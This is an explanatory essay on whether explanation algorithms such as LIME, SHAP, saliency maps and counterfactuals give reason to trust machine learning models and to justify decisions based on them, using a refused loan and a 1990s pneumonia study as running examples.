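# Can explanation algorithms give us reason to trust machine learning and justify its decisions?

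## What are explanation algorithms, and what are they said to provide?

An explanation algorithm is a procedure that takes a trained machine learning model, usually together with one input, and returns a simpler account of how the model behaves. For example, given a bank's credit model and one person's loan application, it might return the three facts that counted most against the applicant. Computer scientists have published many of these procedures over the past decade, under the heading of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). Much of the interest in them comes from the hope that an explanation gives people reason to trust a model and justifies the decisions they base on its outputs.

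### Models, black boxes and interpretable models

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the figures on a loan application, into an output, such as the probability that the applicant will repay. Engineers choose the function's general form, and a training algorithm then adjusts its many internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the known outcomes of past cases. For a credit model, the past cases are former customers, and the outcomes are whether they repaid. The bank can then run the trained model on people it has never dealt with.

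Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two reasons for calling such a model a black box. The function may be too complicated for any human to understand, or its owner may keep it secret. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Large neural networks are black boxes because they are too complicated. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that a network's internal state can consist of millions of interdependent variables. An owner who can see every one of them may still not know why the network scored one applicant below another.

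An interpretable model avoids the problem by being simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. Credit scoring has long used such models. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression, which essentially adds up weighted points for items such as the debt ratio and the number of late payments. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that FICO gives interpretability as a reason for this choice. Rudin's example for predicting rearrest is even smaller, with three if-then rules that use only age and the number of past crimes. No sharp line separates interpretable models from others. Rudin thinks that what counts as interpretable depends on the field, and Lipton adds that a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

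The other route is post-hoc explanation, in which engineers train whatever model performs best, readable or not, and then run a separate procedure to compute an explanation for it. An interpretable model can be read directly, but a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model that produced the output, so one can ask about its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced that output. Writers on the subject do not always distinguish "explainable" from "interpretable". Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) say in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, a paper from IBM Research, that they use the two terms more or less interchangeably.

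Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, give the most exact definition. For them a post-hoc explanation algorithm is a function of functions. Write f for the model, D for the probability distribution of the inputs it might meet, and x for one particular input. The algorithm F takes these and returns a short list of k numbers:

F(f, D, x) → (k numbers)

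An average does the same for a large dataset, mapping it to something small enough to look at. The definition is deliberately broad, and a model's error rate fits it as well as any explanation does. Bordt and colleagues hold that the makers of a given F have to establish separately whether it is faithful, or useful to anyone.

### One refused loan

Suppose a man asks a bank for a loan. He earns £30,000 a year, has missed two payments on earlier debts, and has worked for the same employer for eight years. The bank's model estimates his chance of repaying at 0.55. The bank lends only at 0.70 and above, so it refuses him. (The figures are invented; the income comes from an example by Wachter and colleagues.) The explanation he or the loan officer would then see depends on which kind of explanation algorithm the bank has bought.

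**Feature attribution** gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. It starts from the model's average output and divides the distance between that average and this man's score among his features:

| | Share in the output |
|---|---|
| Average output over all applicants | 0.75 |
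| Income of £30,000 | −0.15 |
| Two missed payments | −0.09 |
| Eight years with one employer | +0.04 |
| Output for this applicant | 0.55 |

The shares in the column always add up to the model's output, one of the properties Lundberg and Lee require of a good attribution. Each share comes from a game theory formula that averages the effect of learning a feature over every possible order of learning the features.

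LIME, the slightly older method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), produces a similar-looking list in a different way. It makes several thousand altered copies of the application, runs the bank's model on each, and records the outputs. It then fits a simple linear model to those results, counting more heavily the copies that most resemble the real application and using only a handful of features so that a person can understand it. The weights of this linear model are the explanation. LIME chooses the linear model that best matches the bank's model for applications similar to this one, with no guarantee that the two match for applicants who differ much from him. LIME is model-agnostic, meaning that it works on any model, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

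**A saliency map** attributes a model's output to regions of an image. If the bank's model also took in a photograph of the house the applicant offers as security, the saliency map would be a copy of that photograph with some regions highlighted, perhaps the sagging end of the roof. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) produced an early version by computing how strongly the score for a category responds to small changes in each pixel. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the network's intermediate results. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, each of which records where in the picture some visual pattern appeared. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much the score depends on it, adds the weighted grids together, and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 squares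 for some common networks, which can be laid over the photograph. Unlike LIME, this method needs access to the network's internals.

A **counterfactual explanation** states what change to the input would have changed the output. In the version by Wachter and colleagues, the bank tells the man that it refused him because his income was £30,000, and that it would have made him an offer at £45,000. An algorithm searches for the smallest change to the real application that would reverse the model's decision, holding every other feature constant. Someone must decide how to measure the size of a change, for example whether £15,000 more income is a larger change than one fewer missed payment. Many counterfactuals are usually true at once, and Wachter and colleagues think it is often more helpful to give a person several different ones than only the one with the smallest change.

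**Similar examples** put past cases next to the present one. The man in the example might be shown beside two former customers with similar incomes who had also missed payments, and who defaulted. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reproduces a screen from a public banking demonstration of IBM's toolkit. An applicant called Robert appears beside earlier customers who resemble him, with the matching values highlighted and a note of whether each repaid. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) argues that a comparison with another borrower may help an AI engineer but be of little or no value to the person refused.

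Arya and colleagues base their classification on such differences between readers. In their loan scenario, the officer, who must check a recommendation, gets similar cases. The refused applicant gets the factors he could change. A bank executive, who cares little about any one customer, gets an account of the model as a whole. One example is a surrogate, a second, simple model that approximates the complicated one across all its inputs. An explanation of the whole model is called global, and an explanation of one output is called local. Nearly all the methods above are local.

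Two newer sources of explanation differ somewhat from these. Language models can write out reasoning before giving an answer, and people often read that text as an explanation of the answer. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input, to find the mechanism that produces its output.

### The promise

"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, states that understanding the reasons behind predictions is "quite important in assessing trust". Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. They propose explaining the individual prediction to address the first, and explaining a well-chosen set of predictions to address the second. In their example, a doctor uses software that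 predicts a patient has flu. LIME shows her that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. She can compare this with her medical knowledge before deciding whether to accept the prediction.

Similar statements soon became a standard way to open a paper. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that to build trust "we must build 'transparent' models that explain why they predict what they predict". They said the purpose of explanations depends on how good the system is. Explanations of a weak system help researchers find its faults, those of a system on a par with people establish "appropriate trust and confidence", and those of a stronger one can teach people to decide better. Lundberg and Lee asserted in the second sentence of their introduction that correctly interpreting a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust", but didn't argue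 for it there. For Arya and colleagues at IBM, insight into how a system decides is "a key component in fostering trust and confidence". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) repeats the claim that explanations can raise users' trust, but asks whether the explanations themselves deserve trust. By 2020 the link was so familiar that a review of the field, *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), could just note that trust is "often mentioned in association with interpretability".

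Standards bodies, journals and companies have gone further and called interpretability necessary. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) collects examples of this claim to dispute it. Shen reads Stanton and Jensen (2021), who wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as holding that explainability is necessary to determine that an AI system is trustworthy. A 2018 editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* called opening algorithms to interpretation "a necessary first step" towards trust, and Google's published advice on AI practice described interpretability as "crucial" to trust.

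The promise about justification is usually less explicit and tends to be implied by the choice of words. In an example from Arya and colleagues, a loan officer consults similar cases to validate whether the model's recommendations "are justified". Selvaraju and colleagues describe a good heat map as one that justifies the predicted category.

Explanations are also said to provide more than trust. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that interpretability can help people check, at least qualitatively, whether a system is fair, private, reliable, robust and usable, and whether it has picked up real causes. Most safety concerns fall under reliability and robustness. Lipton found several of the same goals in the literature, along with others. Scientists hope to draw hypotheses about causes from what a model has learned, engineers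 want to know whether it will still work when conditions change, and critics of automated decisions want a way to contest them. Wachter and colleagues focus on the person affected by a decision, who could use an explanation to understand it, contest it, or learn what would bring a better result next time. They were writing about the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which many people then took to contain a right to explanation. They thought it contained no legally binding right of this kind, and they proposed counterfactuals partly to repair the trust that this gap undermines.

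### Trust, reliance and justification

These claims involve more than one kind of benefit. Raising a user's trust is a change in the user, which a vendor could achieve without determining that the system itself is trustworthy.

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, whether or not the system deserves it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, treats trust as an attitude that researchers can measure by asking people how they feel about a system or infer from how they act. Trustworthiness is the system's actual fitness to be depended on for a stated task. Shen describes the task as a contract that specifies the inputs the system will receive, what it has to do with them, and what counts as success. A credit model might be trustworthy for ranking this year's applicants in one country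 by risk of default, but unfit to rank them fairly or to rank applicants somewhere else.

Warranted trust is trust based on good evidence of trustworthiness. If a loan officer trusts the model because its interface looks professional, that trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent.

Reliance is a behaviour. The officer relies on advice when she follows it. If her employer insists, she may rely on a model she distrusts. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which requires her to tell the two apart case by case. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. The officer can be right often without relying on the model appropriately. If the model is right about 90 applicants in 100 and she accepts every recommendation, she too will be right 90 times, but she will have overrelied on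 it in the other ten cases, the only ones where her judgement could have improved the result.

The word "justification" has two senses. It can mean a good reason to believe that an output is correct, such as that this man really is unlikely to repay the loan. Wachter and colleagues use this sense when they recall the traditional philosophical analysis of knowledge, which holds that a person who knows something must have a good reason for believing it, in addition to the belief being true. Justification can also mean a good reason to hold that a decision was right, such as that the bank acted properly in refusing him. A bank could have excellent grounds for expecting a default and still be wrong to refuse the loan, if the law forbids it to use the fact on which the prediction depends.

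## Does understanding a model give a reason to trust it?

Papers claiming that explanations lead to trust rarely define trust. Lipton considered in 2016 what the word might mean and found problems with the claim under each meaning.

If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, Lipton wrote, then a sufficiently accurate model is demonstrably trustworthy and interpretability "would serve no purpose". The bank in the loan example can check its model's past scores against who repaid, and a list of feature shares adds nothing to that check. Trust might instead mean feeling at ease. Lipton pointed out that people may feel more comfortable with a model they understand, even if understanding it has no other benefit to them. Experiments can test whether explanations produce this feeling, but a positive result would be evidence about the users rather than the model.

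Explanations are more useful when a model is trained for a different goal from the one people want it to serve. Lipton gives the example of a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. The model may predict recorded crime accurately, but the records may reflect racial bias in earlier policing. Officers who patrol a neighbourhood because of a forecast will also record more crime there, which then feeds into the next forecast. A police chief could therefore trust the model to predict recorded crime and still have no reason to trust it when deciding where to send officers.

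Lipton thinks the demand for interpretability generally arises because a model's score on test data (past cases kept back from training) doesn't capture everything people care about. An employer, for example, wants a hiring model to be ethical and legal as well as good at picking productive staff, but only the last of these is easy to express as a number to optimise. This explains why people want something besides accuracy, but it doesn't show that they need an explanation. Lipton says papers on post-hoc explanation should set a clear objective and then give evidence that their explanations achieve it.

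### Reliable and unreliable models, with and without explanations

A model can be trustworthy without an explanation, since many reliable systems are unexplained. Shen mentions aircraft collision systems, which operate without human intervention, and electrocardiogram machines, which doctors trust without knowing how they work. Doctors also prescribe medicines based on trials when nobody knows the mechanism. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually come to trust the device.

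Unexplained systems can also fail badly. Rudin recounts that during the 2018 California wildfires, Google was using a proprietary model from BreezoMeter that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities. Other models rated the same air as dangerous, and people were finding ash on their cars.

Reliable and unreliable models can both be easy to understand. A points-based credit score that ranks borrowers well is reliable and easy to follow, but a rule that lends to everyone with an even house number is even easier to follow and is worthless. Post-hoc explanations are as easy to produce for bad models as for good ones, because a procedure like LIME will accept any model and return a list of features for it. Leblanc (2023) argues in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that interpretability provides "clarity, not a guarantee", since it supplies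 an argument for or against trusting a model.

So an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be trustworthy. It can still be evidence that the model is trustworthy, just as doctors treat a positive test result as evidence of a disease even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the disease. A model can also be reliable without anyone knowing that it is. The standards writers and journal editors who call interpretability necessary could accept every example above and reply that without it nobody can tell which black boxes are reliable.

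### Shen's argument

Shen's paper addresses this reply. Its title states that interpretability is not necessary or sufficient for trust, and that "black-box interaction", the ability to run a model at will without seeing inside it, is necessary and sufficient.

The argument depends on how he sets up the problem. A person trusts a model to fulfil a contract for a stated task, and how far the person should trust it is a probability:

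P(the model fulfils the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

Shen calls each item of evidence a behaviour certificate, meaning an observation paired with a conclusion about what the model will do. Examples include an error rate on new data and a mathematical proof that turning an image upside down cannot change the output.

Shen then ranks four levels of access a person can have to a model. At the first, people do not know the model exists. At the second, they know of it but can run it only in a limited way. At the third, they can run it on any input, and at the fourth, they can also see how it works. Shen defines a task as something one can compute by running the model on data and looking at the output. Anyone who can run the model on any input can therefore compute whether it fulfils the contract, without seeing how it works.

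He compares models with software to address whether understanding a model is sufficient for trusting it. Programmers can trust a very short program after reading it, but they test long ones before releasing them, and the behaviour of some programs can be worked out only by running them. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned that his code might contain bugs because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

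The result depends mostly on how trust is defined. The contract mentions only inputs and outputs, so the inside of the model can matter only as evidence about them, and a person who can observe the outputs directly does not need that evidence. Shen himself writes that the result "concisely follows from definitions". Someone who cares whether a model reached its output for an acceptable reason will object that the contract leaves this out. Shen acknowledges that ethical requirements are hard to express as computable tasks, and that this difficulty has led others to favour interpretability, but he thinks people should work harder at expressing them.

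Being able to run a model on any data also helps little without the right data. Shen distinguishes between contracts that a tester can sample from and contracts that no one can sample from before the model goes into use. A bank ranking this year's applicants can test its model on thousands of similar past applicants, but a bank moving into a new country has none and must infer how the model will behave there from whatever it knows. It can still run the model, but it has no correct answers to compare the outputs with. Shen concedes that evaluation without interpretability can take "enormous effort" in practice, and that looking inside the model can produce useful evidence from little or no data.

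The paper's body is also more cautious than its title. It claims only that black-box interaction is necessary for "many real problems", and Shen accepts that inspection alone can be enough when the model and the contract are both simple. The paper still makes a good argument that interpretability has no special status and has to be justified as evidence about behaviour, alongside tests and proofs.

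### An explanation needs a question

Bordt and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) reach a similar position by drawing on statistics. They call the output of an explanation algorithm a statistic of the model's function, just as a median is a statistic of a dataset. A statistic is useful to a decision-maker only if it has what they call an interpretation, meaning that it formalises a question people already have and the connection between the number and the question is clear.

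A model's error rate on new data passes this test, since a low rate means that the model will probably label the next case correctly. Counterfactual explanations pass too, because it is clear which question they answer and that they answer it only for this applicant. Bordt and colleagues think feature attributions fail. People do want to know which features were important, but the various methods give very different answers, so the methods can't all be formalising the same idea. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computability. In the 1930s, logicians proposed several definitions of a computable function that turned out to be equivalent, which is a good reason to think that they captured the intuitive notion.

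Statisticians have long seen people misuse numbers they do not fully understand. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, assuming that there is no real effect. Many scientists misread it as the probability that there is no real effect. Bordt and colleagues find the same kind of mistake in machine learning when people see that an explanation assigns a share of zero to a protected characteristic, such as race, and conclude that the model is fair.

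Their list of questions that people bring to a model begins with "Should I trust the predictions of the model?", and they doubt that any single statistic can formalise a concept as broad as trust. They recommend that researchers state a narrower question for each method. Where a statistic for a property already exists, as it does for several notions of fairness, they say people should compute it instead of trying to infer the property from a general-purpose explanation. Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020), as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022) describes it, argues that interpretability is only a means to goals such as fairness and privacy, so people should concentrate on the goals and stay open to other ways of reaching them.

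An explanation could still answer a narrow but important question. The best-known example comes from a 1990s hospital study.

### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home, which saves money and is safer for them, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

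Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the weighted-points method that FICO uses. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, and one of the rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Any doctor would find this alarming, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used a model that relied on this pattern to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients would have missed the intensive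 care that lowered their risk.

Test accuracy could not have exposed the error, because the asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care. A model that gave asthmatics a low risk was predicting their recorded outcomes correctly, and correcting it would, if anything, have lowered its score. The researchers needed to know what would happen to asthmatics who stayed at home, but the records did not contain that information, and no one could ethically collect it by sending such patients home. The case is an example of Lipton's mismatch between the training goal and the real one, and it also involves a contract that Shen's tester cannot sample from.

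The researchers inferred, without observing it directly, that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule from the same data. They knew several ways to repair this fault, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive more aggressive care, which could have led a network to learn that pregnancy lowers risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but its developers could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

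Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a model designed to be both accurate and readable. It has the form

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The function g only converts between a probability and the scale on which the contributions add up. A doctor can view each curve as a graph and each pair as a heat map. The model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a black-box method that averages many decision trees.

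The model found the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that this is also because these patients got earlier and more aggressive care. An expert can delete the model's term for any of these factors or redraw its curve.

Someone on Shen's side could answer that black-box testing would have caught the error too. A tester could take a patient's record, switch the asthma entry from no to yes, run the network on both versions, and see whether the predicted risk falls. This would work without access to the network's internals. But the tester would have to think of checking asthma first, and then chest pain, pregnancy and everything else that might matter. People who read the rules came across the suspicious one without looking for it. Shen himself counts this among the advantages of interpretability.

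But the readers caught the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They could have missed an equally harmful pattern that matched medical expectations, or one on which medicine had no view. Caruana (2017) draws a stronger conclusion in a set of lecture slides. He imagines a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95 and says that, for it to be safe to use on real patients, a human expert must first be able to understand and edit it. The pneumonia study supports inspecting a model when its training records reflect treatment that the model's advice would change. It does not show that every medical model must be inspected, or that a model is safe if an expert finds nothing wrong with it.

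A post-hoc explanation can sometimes do what the readable rules did here. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, cite an example from the LIME paper, in which a classifier distinguishes photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by checking for snow in the background. The classifier looks highly accurate as long as the wolves are photographed in snow. Yoon and colleagues want interpretability in addition to testing on real cases. Another of their examples fits Shen's view about as well as their own. Researchers showed that a commercial algorithm applied to millions of Americans each year was biased against Black patients, and they did so from the outside, using large datasets and some ingenuity. Yoon and colleagues say only that seeing the algorithm's reasoning would have made the work easier.

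### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin takes the pneumonia lesson further and argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should build models that can be read directly, like the 2015 pneumonia model, instead of explaining black boxes.

Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, calling it a myth for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful features such as age or income. She says simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared. Her three-rule model for predicting rearrest has similar error rates to COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, though COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results, find faults in the data and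 reprocess it made the final model significantly more accurate.

Readable models also let users see which factors are missing. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who assumes that the score already includes seriousness will combine the score and the seriousness of the crime wrongly. The omission would be easy to see if the model were three rules on a sheet of paper. Long questionnaires also lead to typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and such errors have sometimes decided whether a person got bail.

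Rudin suggests a rule that no one should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

Her evidence is strongest for the tables of data that courts and banks use. She says she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but most of the applications she lists use such tables, and she accepts that interpretability is much harder even to define for images. Where a black box is more accurate, insisting on a readable model means accepting worse predictions. The 1990s project accepted an AUC 0.09 lower on one of its datasets, so some patients would presumably have been sorted less well. Shen argues that a black box which clearly fulfils a contract better than a transparent model is the more trustworthy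 of the two. Lipton warns that transparent models might win doctors' trust in the short term at the expense of better health care later.

### How much a look inside can prove

The asthma rule and the missing factor in COMPAS are both evidence against trusting the model. Shen thinks interpretability is especially useful for finding such evidence, because one piece of bad reasoning shows that a model will fail on a whole class of inputs, whereas dozens of sensible-looking pieces do not show that it will succeed.

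Some invented figures illustrate the asymmetry. Suppose a hospital thinks a new pneumonia model is equally likely to be fit or unfit for deciding whom to admit. An expert inspects it and finds that old age and cancer raise the predicted risk. Perhaps 95% of fit models would show this, but so would 80% of unfit ones, because even a bad model picks up the obvious patterns. The odds that the model is fit rise from 1:1 to 95:80, and the probability from 50% to about 54%. Now suppose the expert had instead found that asthma lowers the predicted risk, which happens in 1% of fit models and 20% of unfit ones. The odds would fall to 1:20, and the probability to below 5%.

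The calculation assumes that the expert sees what the model really does, which is true when the model is readable. With a post-hoc explanation, she must also adjust the percentages for the chance that the algorithm omits an asthma effect the model has or shows one it lacks. The more often the algorithm makes either error, the less its output should change her mind in either direction.

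## Can an explanation justify a decision?

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli says that most research on explainable AI treats explanations as a way for people to assess whether an automated decision is justified. In the loan example, the bank might have to justify its belief that the applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, its decision to refuse him, or its use of the model to judge applicants at all.

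Good reason to believe a model's score may not be enough to justify a decision based on it. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of 0.55, and about 55 in every 100 past applicants with that score repaid. The bank then has good reason to believe the score, and reliabilist philosophers would say that the model's reliability is enough to justify that belief. The bank still refuses him, although he will probably repay, because it lends only at scores of 0.70 and above. Whether the refusal is reasonable depends on why the bank chose that threshold. Say it earns £300 on a loan that is repaid and loses £700 on a default (both figures are invented). Lending to applicants with his score would then lose £150 per loan on average (0.55 × £300 − 0.45 × £700), and the bank would break even at a score of 0.70. If a default cost only £300, the break-even score would be 0.50 and he should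 get the loan. SHAP and LIME can explain his score, but they don't show what the bank gains or loses on a loan.

A bank's use of a model could be wrong even if the scores are accurate and the threshold is sensible. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, imagine a predatory lender that uses an ordinary prediction of default to find people in underserved communities who will accept unusually high interest rates. We can condemn this without looking at the model. In a real case, Chicago sought funding for a list of the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime, on the premise that they would get more social services, but the city used the list only to target them for surveillance.

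### Reasons that cause a decision and reasons that support it

Suppose an explanation algorithm correctly reports that the man's postcode pushed him below the line. This explains the refusal but also gives him grounds to object to it, because a postcode can be a proxy for race, as Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) point out in *Transparency as design publicity*. Now suppose a loan officer defends the refusal by citing the two missed payments in the man's file. Missed payments are a sound reason to refuse a loan, but these played no part in the refusal if the model would have scored him the same without them.

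Philosophers call this the difference between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of the act. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who donates blood because the donation service will test it for a disease he thinks he may have. This explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he knows that his doctor could test him without putting other patients at risk.

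Babic and colleagues think that LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't, since both are post-hoc approximations. The algorithms don't supply good normative reasons either, because nothing in the fitting procedure reliably tracks moral considerations. Babic and colleagues think that people affected by automated decisions have a claim to normative reasons, and that these have to come from humans. They compare the task to that of an American appeals judge, who checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether her stated reasons are sound, but doesn't try to find out what really moved her. Even if she is a former prosecutor who tends to favour the police, the appeals judge still reviews the reasons in her written opinion.

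They concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant, and this exception is important. A bribed judge may write an excellent opinion and reach the same verdict an honest judge would have, but the verdict is still tainted because the bribe caused it. Likewise, if the model lowered the man's score because he lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood, the bank cannot justify its decision by pointing to his missed payments. To justify some decisions, people have to show that a forbidden reason did not produce them, which requires evidence about how the model behaves.

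### Why knowing the rule is not enough

Selbst and Barocas distinguish between inscrutable machine learning models, which people cannot follow even when they can inspect them, and nonintuitive models, which may be easy to follow but rely on statistical patterns that people cannot make sense of. Explanation techniques deal with inscrutability by describing the model's rules. People then have to decide whether the rules are defensible, and Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually do this by intuition without noticing.

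Intuition worked for the asthma rule and the classifier that detected snow because people could tell a story about how each mistake arose. Selbst and Barocas ask what doctors would have done if the pneumonia model had relied on a diagnosis of skin cancer instead of asthma. The doctors would have had no obvious story for the pattern, but they would also have been wrong to dismiss it as an accident of the data.

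One study found that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company involved suggested that such people are informed consumers who make active choices. He may be right, but the study shows only that browser choice and length of employment are correlated. Selbst and Barocas admit that they too were vulnerable to such stories. While writing their article, they disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies were in the snow, and they concluded that the story would have been equally convincing the other way round.

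When people can't judge a rule by intuition, they fall back on a default. Engineers checking a model tend to remove the rules that look wrong and keep the strange ones, which can let through harmful patterns that nobody recognises. Some legal scholars prefer the opposite default: if a hiring model disadvantages a protected group, they would forbid it to use a feature unless someone can tell a story connecting that feature to the job. This can discard true patterns, a serious loss because, according to Selbst and Barocas, much of the value of machine learning comes from finding patterns beyond human intuition.

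An explanation of a single decision is particularly weak evidence about discrimination. It can miss discrimination that works through postcodes, and it can suggest discrimination where there is none. Loi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual explanation might show that the bank would have lent to the man if he had been of another race, even if the developers included race to make the predictions fairer, for example by equalising error rates between groups. To tell whether the use of race is discriminatory, one has to look at the pattern over many decisions.

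### Justifying a system by publishing its design

Selbst and Barocas consider explanations of the model necessary but not sufficient, and suggest also asking the developers why the rules are what they are. A lender might want to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people whom other lenders overlook, and each aim leads to different choices about what the model should predict and what data to collect. Lenders also differ in how they use the result. One might automatically reject everyone with a default risk above 50%, while a local credit union might send everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. Selbst and Barocas want developers to record these choices, the alternatives they considered and their reasons, either in a public impact statement or in a private document that a court can obtain.

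Loi and colleagues develop a similar idea, which they call design publicity. They illustrate most of it with a stadium whose owners are considering face recognition to keep out terrorists. The owners and the vendor would publish four kinds of information:

| | What they would publish about the stadium system |
|---|---|
| Values | It should prevent attacks, be reliable and fair, and avoid disrupting matches |
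| Translation | Admitting a terrorist counts as one error, the same as turning away an innocent fan. Error rates should be equal across race and gender groups |
| Performance | The measured error rates, the data used for training and testing, and the conditions in which the system works less well |
| Consistency | Proof that the same algorithm screens everyone |

Each item is specific enough for critics to dispute. Security experts might object that admitting a terrorist is far worse than turning away a fan. The bank's £300 and £700 are the same kind of choice, and publishing them would let applicants and regulators argue about where the line should be.

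Publishing the design cannot make every prediction correct. More than half of the applicants with the refused man's score would have repaid, and he may be one of them. Loi and colleagues argue that his refusal can still be justified, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that when just institutions are applied consistently, the shares people end up with are just. In the same way, an algorithm with justified goals, constraints and performance gives a procedural justification to every decision that follows from it, including those based on wrong predictions. Making an exception for one person would undermine that justification. They imagine a hospital that allocates a scarce treatment by lottery until an official recognises the head physician's son and gives it to him. Retraining a model also changes the rules, so they say developers should announce it and show that the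 improvement is worth the inconsistency.

This argument can justify the refusal without giving the bank any reason to believe that the man himself would default. It requires a justified design, since an employer could also consistently apply a discriminatory rule, such as filtering applicants by address.

Babic and colleagues likewise look for justification outside the model. They imagine Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A list of how much each feature contributed would not tell him whether his place is fair. He needs to know how the system weighs medical need against the chance of a successful transplant, and whether it excludes his race and religion. In an extreme version, the first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the next 50 go to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. This outcome is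 hard to defend, but if a coin toss had set the order, someone could try to defend the process while regretting the result. Babic and colleagues don't settle whether the process or the outcome matters more in general, though they think a random process would ordinarily be a wrong way to allocate organs.

They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody understands it, just as people trust paracetamol without fully knowing how it works. But another of their examples suggests that this conclusion needs qualifying. To show that understanding an algorithm can lower trust in it, they describe a transparent organ allocation algorithm that is fair except for one rule, which reduces a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. If the algorithm were a black box, people might never discover this rule. Published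 error rates by race and gender might hardly change, and the developers could not document a rule that the model had learned without their knowledge. To find it, someone would have to look inside the model or think to test whether a patient's car affects the result.

### Explaining a model in order to question it

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, want more explanation algorithms to support work like finding such a rule. They divide the field into two cultures, named after the blue teams that defend systems and the red teams that attack them in computer security. "BLUE" explanations are for customers, patients and other users, and are meant to help with trust, ethics and legal duties. "RED" explanations help developers and researchers find faults in a model or learn something from it.

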